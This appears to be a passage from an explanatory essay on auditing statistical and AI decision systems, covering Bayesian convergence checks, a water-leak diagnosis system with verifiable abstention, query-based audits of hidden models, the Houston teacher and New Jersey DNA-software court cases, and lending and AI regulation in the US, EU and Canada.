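W is the average variance within the chains, V is the variance of the chains' means, and n is the number of draws in each chain. If the chains agree, V is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1. Suppose four chains of 1,000 draws each have a standard deviation of 0.15, but two centre on 0.70 and two on 0.90. R-hat is then 1.26, far above the limit of 1.01 that statisticians now commonly accept, and nobody should use the draws.

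A good R-hat is weaker evidence than a bad one. If the posterior has two separate peaks and every chain starts near the same one, R-hat can be 1.00 even though the chains have missed half of the posterior. R-hat also doesn't detect coding errors. If someone types 0.1 instead of 10 for the prior's standard deviation, the chains will still agree, but on the wrong answer. A bad R-hat, meanwhile, can be a false alarm. In a Bayesian neural network, chains may settle in different but equivalent arrangements of the hidden units, so it makes more sense to calculate R-hat for the applicants' probabilities than for the weights.

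Simulation-based calibration is better at finding coding errors. The auditor draws parameter values from the prior, simulates loan outcomes from them, and runs the lender's fitting code on the simulated loans. The auditor knows the true values this time, so they can count how many posterior draws fall below each one. Over many repetitions, with 99 roughly independent draws each time, every count from 0 to 99 should be equally common. If the credible intervals are too narrow, counts near 0 and 99 will be too common. If an approximate method shrank every standard deviation to 60% of its correct size, the 95% intervals would contain the true value only about 76% of the time.

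Code that ignored the loans and returned the prior would pass this check, because the true values also come from the prior. The auditor should therefore also confirm that the estimates move towards the true values as the simulated datasets grow. Because the simulated loans follow the lender's own equation, the check can't show that the equation suits real borrowers. Testing that requires posterior predictive checks and outside data. The check is also slow, since 1,000 repetitions of a model that takes five minutes to fit take more than three days on one machine.

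### When the loan records are confidential

A lender can rarely give thousands of borrowers' files to an outsider, but an auditor without them can still calculate R-hat and the effective sample size from the stored draws, run simulation-based calibration with the code and the prior, and rescore any applicant who agrees to share a file. None of these checks shows that the draws came from the loans the lender says it used.

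Someone with access to the lender's records, such as a supervisor's examiner working on site or an independent firm that both sides trust, has to check that the dataset matches those records. The lender can help by publishing a cryptographic hash of the dataset when it fits the model. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash. The examiner can then confirm that the file they receive is the one the lender hashed, but not that it is complete. The hash would still match if the lender had deleted 500 defaults before computing it.

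Although a Bayesian model gives an outsider no extra access, it makes a partial audit more useful because stored posterior draws and a written prior allow tests that a single set of fitted coefficients does not.

### A leak detector with a checkable record

Very few systems keep such a record by design. *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks* describes one that does. A water company sees an odd pressure reading and has to decide whether to dig. The system's posterior covers possible explanations of that one event: a leak in a particular zone, a surge in demand, a faulty sensor, a wrongly set valve, or nothing that needs action. Before the readings come in, leaks have a total probability of 0.50, demand surges 0.20, sensor faults 0.15, valve errors 0.10 and "nothing" 0.05.

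A hydraulic simulation then predicts the pressures under each explanation, and the likelihood falls as the predictions depart from the readings. Explanations with more adjustable parameters fit the readings more easily, so the formula subtracts ½*k* log *m* from each explanation's log-probability, where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters and *m* is the number of sensors. With 30 sensors, this divides the weight of a leak (two parameters, location and rate) by 30 and the weight of a demand surge (one parameter, size) by about 5.5. Without the penalty, the system mistook demand surges for leaks nine times as often. The formula uses the best-fitting location and rate for each leak instead of averaging over all of them, so the result approximates a full posterior.

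The system recommends digging only if six conditions hold. In the main test these were:

- The leading explanation is a leak, and leaks together have a probability of at least 0.50.
- The suspect area contains no more than 60 pipe junctions.
- The leading explanation is at least 0.12 ahead of the runner-up.
- The runner-up has a probability of no more than 0.20.
- The simulated leak reproduces the readings to within three times the sensor noise.
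- The recommendation implies no unsafe operation.

If a condition fails, the system asks for more measurements or abstains, and gives a human the surviving explanations with the reason for each failure. Suppose a leak has a probability of 0.60, a demand surge has 0.25, and the other conditions hold. The system abstains because the runner-up's probability is above the limit of 0.20. In two harder tests, the researchers raised that limit to 0.30, so with the same posterior the system would send out a crew. When the system recommends digging, a certificate records the thresholds beside the measured values, adding information that the posterior alone leaves out. The certificate also includes a hash of the evidence, which exposes later tampering only if the auditor has an independent copy, since a company able to rewrite the evidence could issue a new certificate to match.

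| Test | Events | Recommendations to dig | Of these, correct zone | Correct when a method had to name a zone for every leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXA7, a simulated network | 550 leaks and false alarms | 223 | 214 | 95 of 300 leaks |
| L-Town, a public benchmark | 33 leaks | 4 | 4 | 5 of 33 |
| City D, a utility's repair records with simulated pressures | 194 repairs | 5 | 3 | 12% |

The last two columns are not directly comparable, because the system chose which events to act on. Four out of four and three out of five are also too few cases to establish a success rate. Their 95% confidence intervals are 40% to 100% and 15% to 95%. The abstentions in City D are easier to defend, because the typical leak there lost about a tenth of a litre per second and changed the pressure at the sensors by about 2 millimetres, while the sensor noise was 15 centimetres. Even with a gauge at each of the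 541 junctions, the strongest reading would have exceeded the noise for only 5 of the 194 leaks. A separate rule used the flow into each district, which was also simulated. It identified the correct district for 85 of the leaks and abstained on the rest.

An auditor can repeat the step from the recorded evidence to the decision, but this checks only the arithmetic, not the evidence. In the study, a language model reviews each numerical summary and may veto a recommendation, though it can't approve one that has failed a condition. It caught all 16 summaries that the researchers had corrupted in ways its instructions covered. The researchers then prepared 64 summaries that broke none of the listed rules but contained figures that could not all be true together. A program that applied the rules exactly as written rejected none of them. The language model rejected at most two at first, but 49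 after the researchers told it to look for any other inconsistency.

An auditor has to rerun the hydraulic simulation to check the evidence itself. The researchers have released their code and fixed the random seeds, but outsiders must ask for City D's network model, and the raw repair register is confidential. The language model also made replay harder because its provider withdrew an earlier version during the study, so the researchers rely on saved transcripts. Nobody has run the system on live pressure data, and the study did not test whether a human auditor could work from its record.

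### Sending queries to a hidden model

An outsider who can't see a model may still be able to send it invented cases. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, worked out how many queries are needed to tell whether a model is sensitive to an input, meaning that changing it alone changes at least one decision. The model's owner answers each query with a decision and an explanation.

Without explanations, the auditor can send the system random pairs of cases that differ only in the input of interest. If 1% of all such pairs get different decisions, 299 pairs give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditor needs more pairs if the share is smaller.

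A counterfactual explanation, here the nearest case that would get the opposite decision, cuts this to a single query if the model is linear. For the refused loan applicant, the nearest approved point, calculated earlier, is 0.86 lower on debt, 1.14 lower on missed payments and 0.71 decades higher on credit history. These changes are proportional to the coefficients 0.60, 0.80 and −0.50, with the signs reversed. The auditor learns the coefficients only up to a common scale, but can still tell which are zero, because an input that the model ignores would not change. This method requires the true nearest point, even if no applicant could reach it. Explanations written for customers usually leave out unreachable points, so they don't guarantee that the auditor can recover the coefficients' proportions.

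Anchor explanations are less dependable. An anchor gives a range for each input within which the decision stays the same. In the worst case, it adds no information beyond the decision, and the number of queries the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. Typical anchors did better in experiments. On a dataset of adult incomes, the auditor needed less than half as many queries to estimate a linear model equally well.

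For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path that a case takes through the tree. In the worst case the auditor has to explore every node, but the averages over 1,000 runs were much lower. These are the results for the deepest trees they tried:

| Dataset and input | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
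| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

All these trees used the input in question, so the averages measure how quickly an auditor finds a sensitivity that exists. Proving that a tree never uses a person's sex could still require exploring the whole tree.

An auditor can read a disclosed posterior without querying the model. The coefficient for missed payments is 0.80, so the model uses missed payments. The posterior also gives the size of the effect, which is more informative than a yes or no, because under a continuous prior no coefficient is exactly zero and every input counts as "used".

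But the disclosed model may not be the one the lender runs. Querying the model doesn't solve this, because Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor can't detect an owner who answers every query from a different model. They suggest having a trusted third party hold the model. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can test them. But checking an anchor's stated accuracy to within one percentage point takes about 18,400 samples by their formula, so going back to random pairs would take less work. They also point to cryptographic proofs as a way to keep the model confidential during an audit, but leave that to future work.

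Disclosure and queries work best together. The disclosed coefficients imply that the refused applicant's default probability would have been 0.40 with one missed payment instead of two. An auditor can send that case to the live system and compare the results. A lender can stage its answers to an auditor more easily than its real decisions, so it also helps to collect some refusal letters from applicants and recalculate those decisions. If the lender secretly used another rule that changed 1% of its decisions, a random sample of 299 would probably include at least one changed decision.

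### The Houston teachers

Schoolteachers in Houston could not do any of this. From 2011 to 2015, their school district rated them partly with EVAAS, a system that the software company SAS ran. It compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average, divided the estimated difference by its standard error, and sorted the result into one of five ratings. A change from −1.99 to −2.01 moved a teacher from "below" to "well below". The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

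The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that neither the teachers nor the district had access to the algorithms, and that the district did not audit the scores. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert had also tried and failed to do so, despite seeing far more of the code than any teacher could. Each score also depended on every other teacher's, and the district had told teachers that correcting one would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change all the other reports.

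The court relied on an earlier case about air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples had been destroyed. A description of the laboratory's methods was not enough, because the controllers needed the samples to run their own tests. A teacher likewise needed more than a general account of EVAAS. SAS has published a white paper on the statistical models, but equations without the students' data would have left the teachers in much the same position as the controllers.

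The court refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure. It rejected their other claims, including that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching, since the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The judge therefore separated whether SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own method from whether the method measured teaching. The teachers won on the first question, but the ruling let SAS keep its trade secrets. If the secrecy was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to drop the policy.

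The case was settled without a trial. In October 2017 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them, according to a union statement reprinted in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017). It also paid $237,000 of the union's legal fees, according to *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method that union said* (American School & University, 2017). The district had already ended its contract with SAS. The American Federation of Teachers expected the settlement to end such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.

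The judgment does not describe EVAAS as Bayesian. Value-added systems often pull imprecise estimates towards the average, as Medicare's hospital model does, and one can read the result as a posterior mean. Whether Houston's scores worked this way made no difference to the case. Even with a full posterior for the score, a teacher could not have checked it without the students' data and the code.

### The DNA program in New Jersey

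TrueAllele, the program in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), uses Bayesian inference to analyse samples that mix DNA from several people. Its developer describes it as a hierarchical Bayesian model (Perlin, *TrueAllele Methods*, 2016), and slides by his company, Cybergenetics (2014), show it sampling from the posterior. The program assigns a posterior probability to each genotype that a contributor to the DNA sample could have. It reports a likelihood ratio, which Cybergenetics (2019) defines as the posterior probability of the suspect's genotype divided by its prior probability. If one person in 1,000 has that genotype and its posterior probability is 0.5, the ratio is 500.

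That ratio is evidence rather than an automated decision, because a judge decides whether a jury may hear it and the jury decides what it proves. Police arrested Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017. Conventional DNA analysis linked him to a ski mask but could not be used on the samples from the guns. TrueAllele identified him as a source of DNA on a revolver and the mask. The defence asked for TrueAllele's source code before the judge ruled on whether the method was reliable enough to use.

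Cybergenetics offered a supervised inspection of the code, allowing only handwritten notes and imposing an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The program has about 170,000 lines, and Perlin himself estimated that reading them would take eight and a half years, so the offer was of limited use. The defence expert also wanted to run and test the code.

The trial judge refused, but the Appellate Division of the Superior Court reversed the decision. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need, as Pickett had, is entitled to the source code and development records under a protective order when prosecutors rely on novel software of this kind. The court did not find TrueAllele unreliable, but sent the case back so that the judge could decide on its reliability after the defence had examined the program.

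Much of the court's reasoning concerns why other evidence was not enough. A likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with, whereas a laboratory can compare a breathalyser's reading with a blood sample. Laboratories can still test the program on mixtures from known people, but a few hundred samples can't confirm ratios of a million or more. If those ratios are right, at most one non-contributor in a million should get one that high. Of the 36 validation studies prosecutors cited, only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six of those and had advised on the seventh. The court also pointed to FST, a New York program that had passed validation studies before a review of its code found that it dropped some DNA locations from the calculation without alerting the user.

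The other side had a respectable case. Eighteen courts had refused access to TrueAllele's code, and the profession's guidelines call for testing, not code review. The judges conceded that testing had first revealed errors in STRmix, a competing program. Testing and code review find different faults, and the FST review is good evidence that an auditor needs both. Someone who only read the code would have trouble spotting a sampler that fails to converge, and repeated runs are much more useful for that. Pickett's lawyers argued that TrueAllele could return very different ratios for the same sample.

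Within two weeks, prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information (Cybergenetics, *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code*, 2021). On the same day, STRmix (2021) published a list of corrections to what outside groups had told the court about its program. Prosecutors in a later New Jersey case still complained that an expert from one of those groups had misdescribed the STRmix errors.

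## What regulators and the law require

The Houston teachers and Corey Pickett each needed a court to decide what they could see. For lenders and many other firms, regulators and legislators have already decided much of what must be disclosed, but their requirements differ. None of the main lending rules requires a posterior, SHAP or LIME, so whether any of them is good enough depends on what the firm has to show and to whom.

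### Bank supervision in the United States

From 2011, large American banks managed their models under a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

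Under this guidance, a bank should explain its model first to its own validators. The agencies want "effective challenge" from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get a model changed. Internal audit generally checks whether the validators did their work rigorously, rather than repeating it. A validator would therefore normally read the posterior, and the internal auditor would read the validator's report.

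Validators first assess whether the model is conceptually sound, which requires a record of the key modelling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgements and selection of data. A Bayesian lender has already written down one of these assumptions, its prior. But validators must also judge the quality of the evidence behind each choice, and the agencies list the number of assumptions among the factors that make a model riskier. A lender that gave its credit history coefficient the sceptical prior from the earlier example would have to explain why, and the posterior does not contain the explanation.

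The agencies accept that studying a model's theory is not always practical, and for some models they suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" instead. A bank that uses boosted trees can therefore offer SHAP values as part of its evidence, and the guidance does not require it to switch to a readable model. The Gaussian process in *SHARC* would not fail to meet this guidance merely because nobody can trace its figures through a formula, but models that set bank capital also face separate approval rules.

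Validators also compare the model's predictions with what happened, which the agencies call outcomes analysis. Suppose the lender approved 1,000 people with an average predicted default probability of 0.12. It should expect about 120 defaults, give or take 20. If 180 people default, something is wrong with the model or the economy has changed, but the posterior on file and the SHAP values for those loans stay the same. The agencies find this comparison particularly useful when a design relies heavily on expert judgement, such as one with an informative prior or Leonelli's expert-drawn network.

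In their guidance, the agencies define "model" to exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. The lender's address blacklist is such a rule, so a validator who kept strictly to the definition would examine the four coefficients in detail but might never look at the rule that stopped the loan.

The guidance also covers models that a bank buys. The agencies expect the bank to understand the model's design and monitor its performance even if the vendor withholds the code, the data or the method. If the vendor discloses no posterior, the bank can still apply SHAP or LIME.

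In *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. It also announced that the agencies would ask for information on how banks use AI, because the new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

### The OCC's AI framework and its critics

On 4 November 2026 the OCC addressed those systems itself, announcing a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The term "super intelligence" comes from a recent executive order and means roughly what US law had called artificial intelligence. The framework leaves models that are neither generative nor agentic under the principles of the April guidance (OCC, 2026).

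A Bayesian scorecard would therefore remain under the April guidance. A system like Leonelli's Glassbox would probably need both documents, one for the language model that reads the file and the other for the network that calculates the probability.

The OCC suggests that banks classify systems by the consequences of a failure and the amount of human oversight rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts. Under this approach, a readable posterior would not by itself reduce the scrutiny a lender faces, because a refused loan matters just as much to the applicant. Explainability can still be one factor in the classification, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

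The law firm also points out that the framework creates no new expectations for banks and does not change their legal duties. This is the main complaint of Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. The group objects that the OCC does not address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

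Part of this criticism seems too strong, because US law already entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons, whatever model the lender uses. The demand for independent audits is harder to dismiss, because neither the April guidance nor the November framework gives outsiders the right to check a lender's model. Better Markets also finds the OCC inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk, and there is some basis for this. Under the framework, banks need not define a separate risk appetite for AI, but Morrison Foerster's summary of its governance section says boards and senior managers may set one.

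Governor Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve raised a different problem that month, warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). PYMNTS adds that an applicant's rights depend on how the lender obtained a rental record, and that the lender must name the company that supplied a consumer report if the report contributed to the refusal. Neither the posterior nor SHAP would be enough to check these points. An auditor would need data on group membership to investigate the proxy, as in the district example, and the lender's purchasing records to find the supplier.

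### Reasons for a refused applicant

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice stating the specific and principal reasons for the refusal, or offer to provide one on request. It can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. The 2026 amendments to Regulation B removed the effects test but kept this duty.

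Under the official commentary to Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must describe factors it actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, according to the commentary. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of credit history" without adding that the history was too short.

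The posterior includes log-odds and credible intervals, which do not belong in the notice, but it does not determine whom the applicant should be compared with. The lender must choose that comparison group before it can use the contributions of 1.20, 0.90 and 0.30 to decide what to list. The commentary describes two acceptable methods and allows others that give substantially similar results. In the first, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed. The second uses the average of all applicants instead.

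If the lender compares the refused applicant with the average of all its applicants, the two methods give different leading reasons, as the earlier example of missed payments and debt showed. A lender that gave only one reason could lawfully give either, without disclosing which comparison it had used. But an auditor can ask the lender to choose one method in advance and keep to it, which would stop staff from picking whichever reason looks better in a particular case.

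The commentary also requires a lender that automatically refuses someone because of one fixed factor, such as a past bankruptcy, to disclose that factor. An applicant refused because of the address blacklist is therefore entitled to learn that the address was the reason. A notice written from the posterior would wrongly give missed payments and debt as the reasons.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In the first, from May 2022, the Bureau said that a lender must not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added in a footnote that post-hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In the second, from September 2023, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest item on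 the Bureau's sample form if that item doesn't reflect the real reason. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit because of where they shopped could not just write "purchasing history".

The footnote is probably the official statement most favourable to reading the model directly, although it supports any readable model, Bayesian or not. But circulars advise other enforcement agencies and do not bind lenders or courts. In May 2025 the Bureau, under new leadership, withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. Its views on AI are a poor basis for an audit, which should rest on Regulation B and its commentary instead. The Act itself requires lenders to give specific reasons, so the Bureau cannot abolish that duty by withdrawing a circular.

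### The procedure "actually applied" in European law

Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

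The Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment. The Court held that the firm must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

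This means that a posterior alone cannot replace an explanation, at least for the person affected. A lender that sent the refused applicant the four means and standard deviations of its posterior would have disclosed only a formula. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The lender could write that it refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 20%, and that this applicant's was 60%. It could add that the estimate would still have been 23% with no missed payments, but 11% with no missed payments and average debt, in which case it would have approved the loan. The lender can calculate these figures from the posterior and the cut-off, but somebody has to choose the comparisons and write them down.

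The words "actually applied" are also a problem for post-hoc explanations. If LIME's straight line fits a black box poorly near the applicant, its coefficients describe a procedure the lender did not apply. SHAP values that exactly divide the real score fit the Court's wording better, but they show how much each input counted, not what would have changed the result. The Court did not rule on any particular technique, so a lender could still argue that a well-tested approximation is good enough.

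The Court also ruled that a firm that regards its method as a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever trade secrets are involved. The authority could therefore act as an auditor with access to material that the applicant may never see, and a stored posterior would make that access more useful.

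The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include most credit scoring of individuals, decisions on eligibility for public benefits, and pricing in life and health insurance. Under Article 13, the firm that supplies the system must enable the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it properly, and must provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and the arrangements for human oversight. Article 86 gives the person affected a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

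An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same classification, so it is likely to have little practical effect before then. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and after C-203/22 many people refused by a fully automated system will already have it. Article 86 should matter more when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score.

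The lender's short logistic model may not fall under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal listed Bayesian estimation among AI techniques, but the final Act has no such list. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 place some established uses of logistic regression outside the definition of an AI system. Posteriors are easiest to read in simple models like the lender's, which are also the models least certain to need an explanation under the Act.

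### Scoring the post-hoc tools against the AI Act

Firms that use black-box models have to choose an explanation method. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to rank ten methods. They rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as stability and whether the explanation includes only inputs that mattered. They then decided which properties each article of the Act requires, grouped these properties under faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and averaged the three groups' scores.

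For Article 86, for example, SHAP scored 5 out of 5 for both required aspects of faithfulness, 4 for both aspects of robustness, and 3 for brevity. Dividing by five gives 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.80, the highest score for that article. LIME's ratings work out at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.40. SHAP also came first for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84, and for the technical documentation that Article 11 requires, with 0.76.

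The figures look more precise than they are. The lowest rating is 1, so a method that failed completely would still score 0.20. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers checked them against the literature and changed them in every case. The ranking held when the researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this does not test the ratings. SHAP's top marks for faithfulness apply to exact values, and its stability rating of 4 assumes a fixed model and input. Hwang and colleagues held both fixed and still sometimes found large differences between repeated runs.

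Sovrano and colleagues present the scores as a guide to choosing a method, not as proof of compliance. They also excluded readable models used directly for decisions, so the study doesn't compare SHAP with a posterior. It supports choosing SHAP over LIME if a firm already has a black box, but gives no reason to prefer a black box with SHAP to the lender's scorecard.

### Canada's guideline for banks and insurers

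Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes a broader approach than the American agencies. Its guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, applies to insurers as well as banks and includes models that use AI and machine learning. Institutions must keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each, and match the depth of their review, documentation and monitoring to that rating. The guideline requires them to account for their models to their own reviewers and the supervisor, but not to customers.

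The guideline doesn't prescribe a type of model or explanation. For a Bayesian model, the prior, the data and the stored draws would naturally belong in the documentation. For a black box, SHAP could help reviewers understand what drives the output. In both cases, the institution would have to show who approved the model, what it may be used for, and how staff would notice if it stopped working.

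### A regulator that accepts posteriors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more familiar with posteriors than most financial regulators are. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on Bayesian methods in clinical trials of drugs and biological products. The guidance shows what an experienced regulator wants to see besides the posterior, but it does not cover automated decisions about patients, so it does not establish that a hospital could justify an algorithm's recommendation with a posterior.

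A company can, for example, define a trial's success as a posterior probability above 97.5% that the drug has a benefit. The FDA wants the company to choose this criterion and the prior before the trial, to justify the prior with evidence, and to report the results under other reasonable priors. It also wants to know how often the design would lead to the wrong conclusion, which companies usually estimate by simulating many trials. The company has to document its software and calculations well enough for reviewers to check them.

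The error rate matters because a prior can make success too easy. With a flat prior, a drug with no benefit would meet the 97.5% criterion in 2.5% of trials. Suppose instead that the company's prior comes from an earlier trial of the same size, which estimated a benefit two standard errors above zero. The new trial's estimate would then need to be only 0.77 standard errors above zero, instead of 1.96. A drug with no benefit would succeed in about 22% of trials, even though each posterior would be correctly calculated from the prior and the data.

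A lender could do the same by simulating applicants whose true probability of default is below the cut-off and reporting how many its system would refuse. None of the lending rules discussed above specifically requires this. The resulting count would give a validator a direct measure of wrongful refusals under stated assumptions, which neither a table of coefficients nor a list of SHAP values provides.

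### When a targeted explanation beats a simple model

Regulators could avoid many of these problems by allowing only models that they can read in full. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask when this would be a mistake. They model regulation as a game between a lender, which chooses a prediction function, and a regulator, whose goals differ slightly from the lender's. For instance, the regulator might care more about losses in a recession or gaps in approval rates between groups.

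The regulator can restrict the lender to a simple model with a few inputs, which lets the regulator see and control everything. Or it can allow any model but require an "explanation", here a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few chosen inputs. The regulator sets the coefficients this regression must have, and the lender meets that requirement while arranging the rest of the model as it likes.

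Let *f* be the predictions the lender would choose and *r* the predictions the regulator would choose. Blattner and colleagues prove that, if the two differ in this way, the complex model with an explanation is better for the regulator when

unexplained part of (*f* − *r*) < unexplained part of *r*

The left side is the average squared error that remains after regressing the disagreement on the inputs in the explanation. The right side is the error that remains after regressing the regulator's preferred predictions on the inputs in the simple model. Complexity is therefore worth allowing if the disagreement is easier to summarise than the regulator's preferred predictions are.

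An example with two yes-or-no inputs, adapted from one of theirs, illustrates this. Half of the applicants have defaulted before, and 30% have a home-equity line of credit, whether or not they have defaulted. The lender and the regulator agree that a past default lowers the chance of repayment by 30 percentage points on average. They also agree that the effect of a credit line is 20 points worse for people who have defaulted. But the lender thinks a credit line raises the chance of repayment by 5 points on average, which is true in normal times, while the regulator is worried about a recession and wants the model to subtract 10 points instead.

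| What the regulator allows | Typical gap from the predictions it wants |
|---|---|
| Any model, with an explanation that covers the credit line | 0 points |
| A simple model that uses only past default | 6.5 points |
| Any model, with an explanation that covers past default | 6.9 points |
| A simple model that uses only the credit line | 15.7 points |

Although past default is the most important input, explaining it is useless here because the two sides already agree about it. Explaining the credit line removes the whole disagreement. If the lender and the regulator disagreed by 10 points instead of 15, the gap in the third row would fall to 4.6 points, and the complex model would beat both simple ones even with the explanation of past default.

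This is a problem for the usual way of reporting SHAP values, which lists the inputs that matter most overall. Blattner and colleagues call this kind of explanation "agnostic" and show that it is generally worse than a "targeted" one, which covers the inputs that best account for the disagreement. If the regulator cares about approval gaps between groups, a targeted explanation covers the inputs that best predict group membership rather than those that best predict default.

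A test of the idea used about 300,000 US credit files and boosted trees with more than 500 inputs. Without regulation, the lender would have approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Regulation using an agnostic explanation reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and regulation using a targeted one reduced it to nearly zero, while the predictions remained good. Restricting the lender to a very simple model made the predictions considerably worse and reduced the gap by only 1.0 point.

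The results are evidence against always requiring a readable posterior, but weaker evidence than they first appear. The simple model in the comparison was a linear regression on a few inputs. An additive model with curves for many inputs would still have been readable to an auditor and might have lost much less accuracy, as it did in the cardiovascular data of Bin Tareaf and colleagues. The theory also assumes that the regulator knows the population, knows what it disagrees with the lender about, and can trust that the explanation describes the deployed model. An explanation designed to show approval gaps could easily miss a risk that appears only in a recession.

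The targeted approach also works with a posterior. The regression in the explanation is the same kind of projection that Woody and colleagues apply to each posterior draw. A regulator reviewing a complicated Bayesian model could choose the inputs for the projection by asking where its interests differ from the lender's, and would also get a credible interval for each coefficient.

### Justification instead of explanation

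In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that explanation is the wrong aim and that people affected by a decision should have a right to a justification instead. They distinguish between motivating reasons, which move somebody to act, and normative reasons, which show that the act was right. A man who gives blood only to get a free test for an infectious disease has a motivating reason, but not a good normative one, because he could see a doctor without putting others at risk. Babic and colleagues argue that SHAP and LIME are meant to provide motivating reasons but fail to do so.

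Babic and colleagues' main analogy is an appeal court. Appeal judges ask whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether the judge made legal errors, not what actually motivated the decision. Babic and colleagues also point out that people trust paracetamol without fully understanding how it works, because they trust the trials and institutions behind it. An algorithm could similarly deserve trust if it is reliable and distributes benefits and harms in an ethically acceptable way.

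They add that understanding a system does not guarantee trust in it. If a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating organs weighed all the right factors but also cut a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car, anyone who understood it would trust it less.

The argument is persuasive about what a posterior leaves out. The refused applicant might accept that the predicted risk was 0.60 and still ask why the lender sets the cutoff at 0.20, or whether it should count a short credit history. The answers involve the cost of a default, the interests of people with little credit history, and the law. A list of contributions, whether from the coefficients or from SHAP, does not supply these answers. The people who run the system would have to justify their choices, and Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone should automate that justification.

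Justification seems too weak to replace explanation, however. In the red sports car example, the algorithm is unjustified because of a factor in its calculation, and someone has to discover that factor before anyone can object to it. An auditor who could read the model would see it at once, but one who looked only at who received organs would have to think of comparing the owners of red sports cars with everyone else. Without an accurate account of what a system does, an operator could give an excellent justification that doesn't apply to the system in use.

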